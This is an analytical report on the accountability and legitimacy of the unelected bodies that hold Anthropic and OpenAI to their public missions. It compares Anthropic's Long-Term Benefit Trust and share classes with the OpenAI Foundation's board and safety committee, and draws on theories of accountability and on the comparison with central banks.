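# Who oversees the overseers? The accountability and legitimacy of unelected trustees of AI company missions

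## Who are the trustees of AI company missions, and what can they do?

Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI systems, have both promised to serve a public mission as well as make money. Each has given a small unelected body some power to hold it to that promise. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which has seats for five people with no financial stake in the company and elects most of the company's directors. OpenAI's is the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. Legally, only the Trust's members are trustees, while OpenAI's are directors of a charity, but this report calls both groups trustees because their jobs are much the same.

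The trustees' role exists because AI companies believe their products could do great good or great harm. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL in October 2026, says Anthropic has warned that its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people. A company that believes this and keeps building is asking everyone else to trust that it will slow down or stop when the danger calls for it, even if stopping costs a fortune. Its managers are poor judges of whether they have kept that promise because they made it, and its investors want a return on their money. Someone else has to check, and Anthropic has given that task to a small group of trustees.

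Anthropic closed its initial public offering on November 20, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all. Everyone who bought shares now has a reason to care how fast the company grows.

### Boards, shares and missions

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Managers make the other decisions. Whoever elects the directors therefore has great but indirect power over the company. A shareholder who opposes a decision cannot cancel it and can only try to elect directors who will.

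A share ordinarily carries both a vote and a claim on the company's profits. A company can separate the two by issuing several classes of share, some with many votes for each dollar invested and others with few or none. Founders like this because they can sell most of a company and still control it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the finance professor Jay Ritter found more than one class of share at 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025. Unlike most of them, Anthropic created classes that carry votes but no claim on profits.

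Trustees hold property that they must use for other people or for a stated purpose. The property is often a house or a family's savings, but in Anthropic's case it is one share.

A nonprofit has no shareholders or other owners to elect its board, and it must use its money for its purpose. It may still control a for-profit company, in which case it is called that company's nonprofit parent.

Anthropic and OpenAI's business are also both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its share sale, lists three things its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly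 building and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The law doesn't specify how to weigh the three against each other, so a board could defend giving up very little profit for the mission or a lot. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted something stronger for this reason. Directors of a public benefit corporation may put the public first, but no one other than shareholders can hold them accountable if they don't. The Trust is Anthropic's attempt to give someone else that power.

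### Anthropic: one share, four directors

Anthropic had five classes of stock after its offering. The "general vote" in the table covers matters put to shareholders generally, such as shareholder proposals and the election of some directors.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, and together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
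| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Power to elect and remove most directors, with no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A vote on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

Class T and Class F consist of a single share each, and together they determine who sits on the board. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the Trust fills four of the seven board seats and the general vote fills the other three. The co-founders' one share outweighs all Class A shares combined, so the co-founders decide those three seats whenever most of them agree. If most of them cannot agree, Lichtenberg reports, their votes follow the split among the Class A votes. Popular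 AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, rightly warns against adding the Trust's and co-founders' powers together or comparing them as percentages. The co-founders' 50.1% applies only to the general vote, while the Trust fills its four seats through a separate vote in which no one else takes part.

Outside investors come a distant third. By Zinner's figures Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. Both hold Class N, so neither has any say in the general vote. (Their commercial contracts with the company are another matter.)

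Class T has no expiry date, but the co-founders lose Class F once their number in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. So the present division of power between founders and trustees is meant for the founders' time at the company, and the Trust is meant to outlast them. KSL reports that once Class F has gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. This is an old defense against hostile takeovers, because a buyer can replace only about a third of the directors in any one year.

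The trustees' four seats on Anthropic's seven-member board give them a majority only when all four are filled, and in early October 2026 one was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the board at that time. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom a class of investors elected under the rules of the time. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a three-to-three tie, so until the trustees filled the empty seat, the casting vote belonged to the manager whom their directors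 were there to oversee. According to Zinner, under the final prospectus the trustees also need an additional approval for one of their four seats.

The Trust had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic went public. Sitting trustees choose new ones. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In July 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, appointed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stated that the trustees own no equity in the company and are independent of its management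 and investors.

Anthropic describes the Trust in its prospectus as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Each of these fields except AI safety is easy to match to a trustee on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters a good deal if the trustees are supposed to notice for themselves that a model is dangerous, but less if their work is to pick sensible directors.

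The trustees' best chance of noticing what the company is doing may be a right to advance notice. Under the charter that applied just before the offering, Anthropic had to tell the Trust before taking certain actions, including, according to loops, transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else or transferring a majority of the company's shares. This presumably gives the trustees time to act through their directors. The same charter gave them one true veto, over any conversion of their Class T stock into ordinary shares. That veto protected the Trust's own position but did not cover the company's conduct.

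Press accounts sometimes credit the trustees with more power than Anthropic's filings do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a Trust that can block important company decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. The complaint about secrecy was fair at the time, since loops had pointed out two weeks earlier that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. The claim that the Trust can block decisions is more doubtful. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the Trust can elect and remove directors, but that Class T stock otherwise has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Popular AI notes that in the October filing the company expressly denied the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can choose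 directors and offer advice, but they do not approve models, budgets or contracts.

Choosing directors gives the Trust more influence than a list of its formal powers would suggest. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, the board must approve a merger or a change to the company's charter before shareholders can vote on it. The co-founders therefore cannot use their majority in the general vote to pass either measure if the board refuses. Four directors acting together can also replace the chief executive. Two of the Trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee when KSL described it in October.

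The trustees' power also has limits. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust's designers described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as leaving a similar power with the co-founders and employees acting together.

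### OpenAI: a charity above the company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a business, and in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation owns only 26% of the business but controls it through the right to appoint and remove every director. OpenAI confirmed this right in a memorandum with the attorney general of California, one of the restructuring agreements it made with California and Delaware.

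The OpenAI Foundation formally has more power over its company's board than Anthropic's trustees have over theirs, because it could remove every director. Anthropic's Trust can remove the four directors it elects but has no power over the other three, so it could not remove a co-founder from the board.

The OpenAI Foundation's trustees can also intervene directly in product releases through the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board. The California memorandum explicitly authorizes the committee to require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic lists no similar power for its Trust. The committee can act without waiting for a board election, persuading a majority of the company's directors, or showing that anyone broke a rule.

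OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's written procedure for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The committee can overrule the release decision, but a member must first know enough, and worry enough, to try.

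Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so many of the people who can dismiss the company's directors would be dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept two Foundation directors partly out of this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board as an observer without a vote.

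A comparison of the two designs should consider the trustees' independence as well as their formal powers. OpenAI's trustees can do more than Anthropic's, and do it faster, but several of them are also directors of the company they oversee. Anthropic's trustees have no shares in the company or seat on its board that could cloud their judgment. Readers will prefer OpenAI's arrangement if they think the main danger is a slow or weak overseer, and Anthropic's if they fear one with divided loyalties.

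Neither has a close equivalent elsewhere in the industry. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, Google's founders hold most of the votes in Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, through similar shares, and Elon Musk controls the maker of the Grok models. None of the three companies has an outside body that elects its board for the sake of a mission.

### How an objection becomes a decision

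Suppose Anthropic is about to hand a very capable model to another company, and one of the Trust's members thinks this is reckless. That member cannot stop the handover directly. Several other people or groups would have to act on the objection before it bound anyone.

The trustee first has to learn of the plan. The pre-offering charter required advance notice of a transfer of this kind, so the trustee would probably find out in time. An ordinary product launch is not among the examples that loops gives of cases requiring notice, and the trustees may depend on what managers and directors choose to tell them about a launch.

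The trustees can also advise the directors or management. This may be enough in a company that wants to keep their goodwill, but nobody has to follow the advice. A trustee who objects must also persuade colleagues, because the Trust has a single share and must vote it as a body.

If advice fails, the trustees can use their control of four board seats. They can fill a vacancy with someone who shares their concern, or replace a director who does not. This is their only hard power over the company's conduct, and it does not let them dictate how directors vote. Directors owe their duties to the corporation, not to the trustees, and must weigh all three of the interests set out in law, so even a newly elected director may look at the evidence and side with management.

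The matter may or may not then reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for management to defer to the board on whether to release a model. Four directors who want a say can presumably put the question on the agenda themselves, since a board has general authority over the company's business. To win, they need all four of their votes, or three and the vote of a director elected by the general vote. Without that ally, they tie or lose if one of the four seats is vacant or one of the four doesn't vote with the others.

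A chief executive who lost such a vote would normally comply. If the chief executive refused, or formally complied while the work continued, the directors' last resort would be to appoint someone else. The Trust's four directors have the votes to do this even if every other director opposes them. Dario Amodei would no longer run the company, but he would keep his board seat, because the trustees do not fill it.

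At OpenAI the route can be much shorter. The Safety and Security Committee could directly order the company to halt a release, and refusing would break the company's commitment to a state attorney general. The longer route would be needed only if managers defied the committee or the dispute were not about safety. The Foundation's board could then replace the company's directors, who could replace the chief executive.

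The longer route is slow at either company. Finding a new director, briefing the board and holding a vote takes days or weeks, while managers can release a model in an afternoon and cannot fully undo what users have already done with it. Even if the trustees complete every step, the outcome may be reversed. OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board took the final step on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was reinstated four days later.

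## What makes an unelected overseer accountable or legitimate?

Critics who call the trustees unaccountable are making a different complaint from those who call them illegitimate. A person or body can have accountability without legitimacy, or the reverse. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Legitimacy means having the right, not just the power, to make decisions that bind or affect other people.

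Someone can be accountable without having legitimate authority. A crime boss's debt collector has to report what he collected, answer the boss's questions about it, and suffer if the sum is short, but he has no right to the money. Criminal jurors are much less accountable. In the United States and England, they give no reasons for their verdict, and nobody may punish them for acquitting a defendant whom everyone else thinks guilty, yet most people accept that the decision is legitimately theirs to make.

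A reform can therefore make trustees more accountable without making them more legitimate, or the reverse. Having to defend each decision before a panel of experts would make them more accountable, but a panel with no right to decide for the public could not give them that right. They would have it if the public elected them, but they might still explain nothing until the next election.

### Answering to whom?

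*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", meaning whoever the actor answers to, such as a minister, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish an agency but can expose its mistakes to a parliament that can.

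Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only passing on information. He also does not count transparency as accountability, because publishing a document doesn't oblige anyone in particular to read it and respond. An annual report from the trustees would provide useful information, but it would make them accountable only if some identifiable body could question them about it and act on bad answers.

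Committees also create what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where outsiders cannot tell which member did what. Anthropic's trustees vote as a body, so a trustee who argued for removing a director may look the same from outside as one who argued against it. Holding every member answerable for what the group did is often unfair, but Bovens allows that it can suit small bodies whose members decide together, such as cabinets, and a trust with five seats is small enough.

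*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) gives two answers to the question of who the forum should be. Under the delegation model, people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it. Under the participation model, they answer to those affected by their decisions. At the World Bank, these two groups are very different. The major financial powers control its executive board, and Grant and Keohane note that senior officials who badly antagonize the US government, as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz did, have to resign. Under the delegation model, this is how accountability should work, but the poor people who live with the Bank's policies have no comparable power over it.

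In a democracy, voters both delegate power and live under it, so this difference is easy to miss. For AI trustees, those who delegated power and those affected by it are different groups. Anthropic's founders set up the Trust and its shareholders accepted it by investing, while OpenAI's founders created a charity, but both companies' missions name humanity as the beneficiary. Trustees who answer to those who delegated the power answer to the people they are there to restrain. The alternative is to answer to those affected, who number more than eight billion and have no means of questioning or dismissing the trustees.

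Grant and Keohane do not expect world democracy to solve this. They point out that if being affected by a decision entitled people to a say in it, anyone who buys gasoline could take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. No worldwide public has the legal standing to act, and few people regularly discuss public questions across borders.

The trustee model, a version of the delegation model, helps a little. Its standard for officials with discretion is whether they faithfully carried out the duties of their office, even against the wishes of whoever appointed them. Grant and Keohane's example is a judge, who sometimes has a duty to defy the people who gave her the job. So a member of Anthropic's Trust who opposes the founders may be doing what the founders set the Trust up to do. Someone must still decide whether that trustee was being faithful or merely stubborn. A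 court can decide whether the trustee obeyed the law, but under the delegation model it falls to the founders to decide whether the trustee judged well.

Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability, which operates after the fact, from checks and balances, which prevent an act unless several parties cooperate. The trustees have some of each kind of power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee acts as a check when it halts a release. Anthropic's trustees rely mostly on accountability, since they usually have to wait until a director has disappointed them before they can act.

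### Where could a right to decide come from?

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish between an institution that people believe has the right to rule and one that actually has it. Famous trustees with good press might be believed to have that right without having it. Buchanan and Keohane add that a legitimate institution gives people a reason to go along with its decisions, including those they dislike. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason. Anthropic's shareholders and executives are in a similar position because they joined a company whose rules include the Trust. People who have never dealt with Anthropic have made no such agreement, so they would need a different reason to accept the trustees' view that a risky model was worth releasing.

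The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and consent, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving citizens' problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, including how open it is and whether officials have to account for what they do.

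The trustees have little claim to the public's consent, because founders and investors agreed to the arrangement without asking anyone else. Fair and open procedures would be easier to achieve. The trustees could start giving reasons for their decisions and hearing objections without new legal powers.

Good results are an unreliable basis for legitimacy. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that it is foolhardy for a public institution to rely on continued success, because every policy sometimes fails badly and legitimacy is what sustains the institution when that happens. The results of AI trustees are also hard to judge. If nothing terrible happens, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees did their job well or did nothing about a danger that was never real. Proof that they did it badly may come too late to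 be useful.

Buchanan and Keohane draw on all three grounds in their standard for bodies that no electorate controls, such as the World Trade Organization. Such a body should have the continuing consent of democratic states, although that alone is not enough. It should not persistently violate basic human rights. It should provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and its conduct should roughly match its stated goals and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough information to check whether it meets these criteria and to argue about what it is for and whom it should answer to. The human rights criterion is close to a minimum requirement, but a body can fall short on one of the others and still have a reasonable claim to legitimacy.

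The demand for information is especially important because outsiders rarely know enough to apply the other conditions directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to someone buying a used car. If the seller refuses to let a mechanic inspect the car, the buyer can fairly assume that something is wrong with it. Similarly, an institution that keeps withholding information its critics need creates a presumption that it is illegitimate. This argument is awkward for Anthropic, which had still not published the trust agreement weeks before it sold shares to the public.

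The standard does not fit a company perfectly, since it was meant for bodies that states create. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, asks whether non-state bodies have to meet different requirements. He answers that the requirements depend on which communities must accept a body's authority and on the wider norms around them. An investor, an employee and a government would probably expect different things from an AI company's trustees. But Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public, so he evidently thinks it can apply outside its original setting.

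Government consent is the condition that most clearly separates the two companies. OpenAI has restructuring agreements with California and Delaware, while Anthropic's Trust has no comparable agreement with any government.

### The comparison with central banks and courts

The best defense of the trustees is that democracies regularly give great power to unelected people, often with good results. Ben Bernanke, one of the trustees, was himself such an official. Tucker (2020), writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, lists him among the officials who became the faces of the response to the 2008 financial crisis, and observes that eighty years earlier that face was President Roosevelt's.

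The usual argument for independent central banks, as Jens van 't Klooster explains in his review of Tucker's book *Unelected Power*, is that politicians find it hard to keep a promise of low inflation. A government may mean its promise, but everyone knows that it will come under pressure to let prices rise, for instance by making borrowing cheap before an election. Firms and investors expect this and set their prices accordingly, so inflation arrives even if the government would have kept its word. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. The promise becomes believable when officials who never face an election set interest rates.

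An AI company that promises to stop when its models become too dangerous has the same problem. Even if its managers are sincere, the danger may look smaller than they expected once they have a finished model and a rival is about to launch. Outsiders can anticipate this and will discount the promise. Trustees who own no shares make it more believable, much as not having to win elections makes a central banker's promises more believable.

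Tucker accepts the argument for central banks but thinks they need more. Expertise does not supply the rest, because a body of experts could simply give public advice to an elected decision-maker, as Tucker (2018) points out in a lecture on his book *Unelected Power*. By that reasoning, a trustee's knowledge of national security is a good reason to listen to the trustee but not a reason to let the trustee decide.

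Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the seven conditions in Tucker's book for handing power to an independent agency. The trustees meet one of them, the need for credible commitment, and may meet another, that society can reward officials with esteem. Tucker relies heavily on esteem, because officials who value their good name above popularity or their next job have a reason to stick to the task. The Trust's members certainly have reputations to lose, but trustees who work in private will get little credit for courage or blame for cowardice, because people can't see what they do.

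Tucker also wants officials to have tools they can confidently expect to work, and a community of experts outside the agency. Many independent researchers already study the risks of AI. Trustees have less reason to be confident in their tools, because nobody has evidence about replacing an AI company's directors comparable to the decades of evidence central banks have about raising interest rates.

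The comparison with central banks weakens further because the trustees' goal is harder to measure. A legislature can tell a central bank to keep inflation at 2% a year, and anyone can later check whether it did, but no figure measures the long-term benefit of humanity. Tucker argues that a vague goal is hardly a commitment, because it does not constrain the person pursuing it. If an agency has several goals, he wants them ranked in strict order of priority. Anthropic's directors have no such ranking for the interests they must balance, so the trustees who choose the directors have no clear standard for judging their performance.

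OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a narrower job, so outsiders could more easily judge whether it halted a model that it should have halted. But they would need to see much of what the committee saw. Bank supervision has the same problem. Tucker calls it a "trust us" regime because supervisors insist that they cannot publish the state of a bank, so nobody can judge their work until a bank fails.

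Two more conditions are that society's preferences are reasonably stable and that the agency does not have to make big choices about values, the balance of political power, or who gains and who loses. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but people disagree about how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress. A powerful model may also put some people out of work and make others rich. Tucker would leave choices like these to elected politicians.

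Central banks may not meet that standard themselves. Van 't Klooster cites a Bank of England estimate that its bond-buying program after the financial crisis raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households by about £3,000 each, and that of the wealthiest by an average of £350,000. If a central bank can make choices on this scale and remain legitimate, perhaps trustees can too, although a central bank has a legislature above it and the trustees do not.

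This is Tucker's remaining condition, and it carries the most weight. Elected representatives set the agency's goal after public debate, monitor how the agency pursues it, and can rewrite or withdraw its powers. The agency answers to the legislature for how it does the job, and legislators answer to voters for having given it the job. An independent central bank is therefore not a fourth branch of government in Tucker's view, since it exists at the assembly's pleasure. (He makes an exception of the European Central Bank, whose mandate lies in a treaty.)

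Legislative oversight can be weak in practice. An extract from Tucker's book opens with a British member of parliament, George Mudie, complaining to the governor of the Bank of England in 2011 that politicians could only "ask simple questions and listen to your very erudite explanations." But Mudie and his colleagues could at least vote to change the Bank's mandate.

No legislature wrote the trustees' mission or has the job of supervising how they pursue it. Congress could regulate Anthropic, but it could do that even if the Trust did not exist. The stockholders could use the "failsafe" to override the trustees and take back their power. But the stockholders belong to the group whose promises the trustees are there to enforce, as if commercial banks could vote to change the central bank's mandate.

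OpenAI's trustees come closer to meeting Tucker's condition, because the company made its restructuring agreements with elected attorneys general. Those officials can insist that the Foundation keep to its purpose, but they did not choose that purpose, and no public debate preceded it.

Van 't Klooster finds between 17 and more than 40 separate requirements in Tucker's principles, depending on how one counts, and doubts that failing one makes an institution illegitimate. Meeting them all might be sufficient for legitimacy but not necessary. This argument is persuasive for a minor requirement, such as the one against ruinous fines, but less so for the trustees' lack of a mandate from elected officials. Tucker answers the objection that nobody elected central bankers by pointing out that elected officials gave them their mandate and can change it. The trustees face the same objection and need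 a different answer.

Even an act of Congress could authorize trustees only on behalf of Americans, while the trustees' mission covers everyone. Similarly, Van 't Klooster notes that most people affected by the Federal Reserve's decisions cannot influence those decisions, because many live outside the United States.

Judges, like trustees, have no numerical target, but their power is limited in other ways. They decide disputes that other people bring to them, mostly under laws that a legislature can amend, and they usually publish reasons that a higher court can reject. With those limits in place, Tucker notes, we do not want legislators to be able to compel judges to explain themselves. Trustees work from a mission a sentence long, and no higher body can correct an honest mistake of judgment.

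### Do private owners need a mandate?

Tucker's principles may seem demanding for people who vote one share in a company. They are meant for the state, which can tax and punish people, and the trustees can do neither. On this view, the trustees' power is private, so they need no more of a mandate than any other owner. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta without the public's permission. Anthropic's founders could have kept the same kind of control, but they gave some of it to people with no stake in the profits. It would be odd if power that was legitimate when the founders held it became illegitimate when they gave it to the trustees.

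This argument is good but limited. The trustees have taken nothing from the public, and shareholders who bought into a company with a Trust cannot fairly object when the Trust elects directors.

Knowing who delegated power to the trustees does not tell us what they owe to everybody else. Grant and Keohane warn that people who look for accountability only where someone has delegated power will overlook multinational companies, which acquired their power without the world's permission. Shareholders are a poor substitute for outside scrutiny, because they have little reason to object when the company gains at other people's expense. When activists attacked Nike in the late 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories, they had a serious complaint even though the company had not necessarily broken any law.

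Ownership has always had limits of this kind. Nobody has to win an election to own a dam, but the people who live below it can reasonably demand inspections, and the more of them there are, the less right the owner has to decide alone how to run it. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, which says its AI might one day put a very large number of people at risk.

The trustees also claim to act for humanity, which an ordinary owner does not. Campaign groups make similar claims, and Grant and Keohane describe how one of them went wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dispose of its Brent Spar oil installation at sea, alleging that it contained 5,000 tons of oil. Greenpeace later had to admit that this was a great overestimate. People with no financial interest in a question can still be mistaken about what the public interest requires.

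I think the private-power reply therefore covers some decisions better than others.

 

A company generally needs nobody's permission to hold back a product, so trustees who stop a release can rely on the company's rights as owner, even if the delay makes some patients wait longer for a treatment. Releasing a model that might endanger strangers is different because they bear the risk. The trustees' approval may be a sensible precaution, but it cannot replace the public's consent, and a government that disagrees with them has no duty to defer.

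### Six tests

Independence and accountability conflict. A trustee whom the chief executive can dismiss at will is easy to hold to account but useless as a check, and one whom nobody can dismiss can ignore good pressure as well as bad. Central banks address this by giving officials secure jobs while letting the legislature change the mandate. Other overseers balance the two differently, and they can be compared using six questions.

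1. Who selects the overseers? Whoever controls appointments can undo an institution's independence without changing its rules. Tucker's example is Arthur Burns, a leading economist who, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, put Richard Nixon's 1972 reelection ahead of the Fed's legal mandate.
2. Who must receive reasons for their decisions? By Bovens's definition, this has to be a particular person or body with the standing to ask questions, and a general audience does not count.
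3. Who can remove them, and on what grounds? A power of removal protects the public only if the people who hold it want what the public wants.
4. What do they disclose? Outsiders need the rules that govern the overseers as well as some account of what the overseers did and why.
5. How independent are they of the people they oversee? Shares and salaries matter here, but so do friendships, seats on the same board and reliance on managers for information.
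6. Did the public authorize their power, and could it take that power back? A law that a legislature can repeal is the clearest case. An agreement with an elected state official goes part of the way, and a company's own charter does not go far at all.

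## Who chooses the trustees, and who can replace them?

At both companies, the existing trustees choose new ones, which makes each body a self-perpetuating board. Many hospitals, universities and charities have boards of this kind. Shareholders and the public have no vote on who becomes a trustee at either company.

### How Anthropic's trustees get and keep their seats

The Trust grew out of a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021. When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, the company had chosen the first five trustees itself, because there were no sitting trustees to do so. Anthropic said its board chose them after a year-long search for people of strong character who understood AI's risks and benefits. At least one press account credited the company's executives instead. The difference matters little, because two of those executives,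 Dario and Daniela Amodei, also sat on the board.

Since then, a new trustee has needed a majority vote of the existing trustees. The company has no vote, but the Trust's designers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Candidates may also meet the executives. When Richard Fontaine joined, he said in a statement published by Anthropic that he had talked to both Amodeis and the Trust.

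Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that the trustees must also notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board before appointing a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, which would exclude her, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most of the board seats.

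Neither consultation nor notice is a veto. Trustees who disagree with the company about a candidate can go ahead anyway.

Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. The designers chose short terms so that trustees would often re-evaluate one another. To keep a seat, a trustee must therefore satisfy the other trustees each year, and nobody outside the Trust votes on the decision.

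Trustees who want a colleague gone can wait for that colleague's term to end. When the Trust's designers and Anthropic described it in 2023, they listed no grounds for earlier dismissal and no way for directors, executives or shareholders to dismiss an individual trustee. A Delaware court can still remove a trustee for a breach of trust, and stockholders could presumably use the "failsafe" to change the rules for choosing trustees.

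Anthropic did not publish the full trust agreement until October 26, 2026, when it filed the agreement with its prospectus. Before then, loops had warned that the agreement might contain further conditions on who could become a trustee. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the agreement among the filing's 33 exhibits. Investors had less than four weeks to read it before the offering closed.

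### What three votes can do

One-year terms and majority voting give a determined majority a great deal of power. Suppose all five seats are full, renewing a trustee takes a majority vote, and trustees may vote on their own renewal. Three trustees, Ana, Boris and Carla, always vote together, and the other two, Dev and Erin, often disagree with them.

When Dev's term ends, he loses the vote on his renewal by three to two. The three then choose his replacement, even if Erin objects, and replace her the same way when her term ends. Every term ends within 12 months, so by then all five seats depend on the same three people. The three can't tell the two newcomers how to vote, but the newcomers know that the three will decide whether they stay.

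The result is less certain if trustees may not vote on their own renewal, because the order in which terms expire could then decide who controls the Trust. If Dev's term ends first, he loses three to one, and a replacement who sides with the majority makes it safe. But if Ana's term ends first, Boris and Carla tie with Dev and Erin, and Ana loses her seat.

Vacancies make it easier for a few trustees to take control. If a majority means a majority of those in office, two of three sitting trustees can outvote the third and fill both empty seats, giving them and their appointees four of the five votes. The Trust had three members in the autumn of 2026, just before Christopher Stubbs joined. Nothing suggests that any of them tried this, but the rules would not obviously have prevented it. The same rules would also let three conscientious trustees remove two who had stopped doing the job.

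### Who has served since 2023

| Date | Joined | Left | Seats filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson, Neil "Buddy" Shah | | 5 |
| December 2023 | | Matheny | 4 |
| April 2024 | | Christiano | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Bahl, Robinson | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | | 4 |
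| August 2026 | | Cuéllar | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | | 4 |

Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's work. Christiano left to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Bahl ran Evidence Action, a development charity, and Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Both spoke warmly of the company when Anthropic (2026) announced that they had finished their terms, but the company did not say whether either had wanted another term. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, stayed for about seven months. Kahn reports that he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

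Shah is the only founding trustee who remains. The Trust is meant to have five members, but it has had at least one empty seat since Matheny left, and it had only three members for about 14 months, from April 2024 to June 2025. Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings joined Anthropic's board as the Trust's choices during that period, and two trustees' votes may have been enough to choose them.

### Did the Trust lose its expertise in AI safety?

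Others share Mowshowitz's view that the Trust does not look like an AI safety body. Christiano was the only founding trustee whose career was in technical AI safety. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. None of the four trustees who have joined since he left specializes in technical AI safety. Yet Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, as the company did when it announced the Trust in 2023.

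Matheny brought national security experience to the Trust from the start, so Fontaine restored a field that it had lost. Christiano left for a government job, and there is no sign that his colleagues wanted him gone. National security therefore does not appear to have pushed AI safety out. But the trustees have had more than two years to find another safety researcher and have chosen other people each time.

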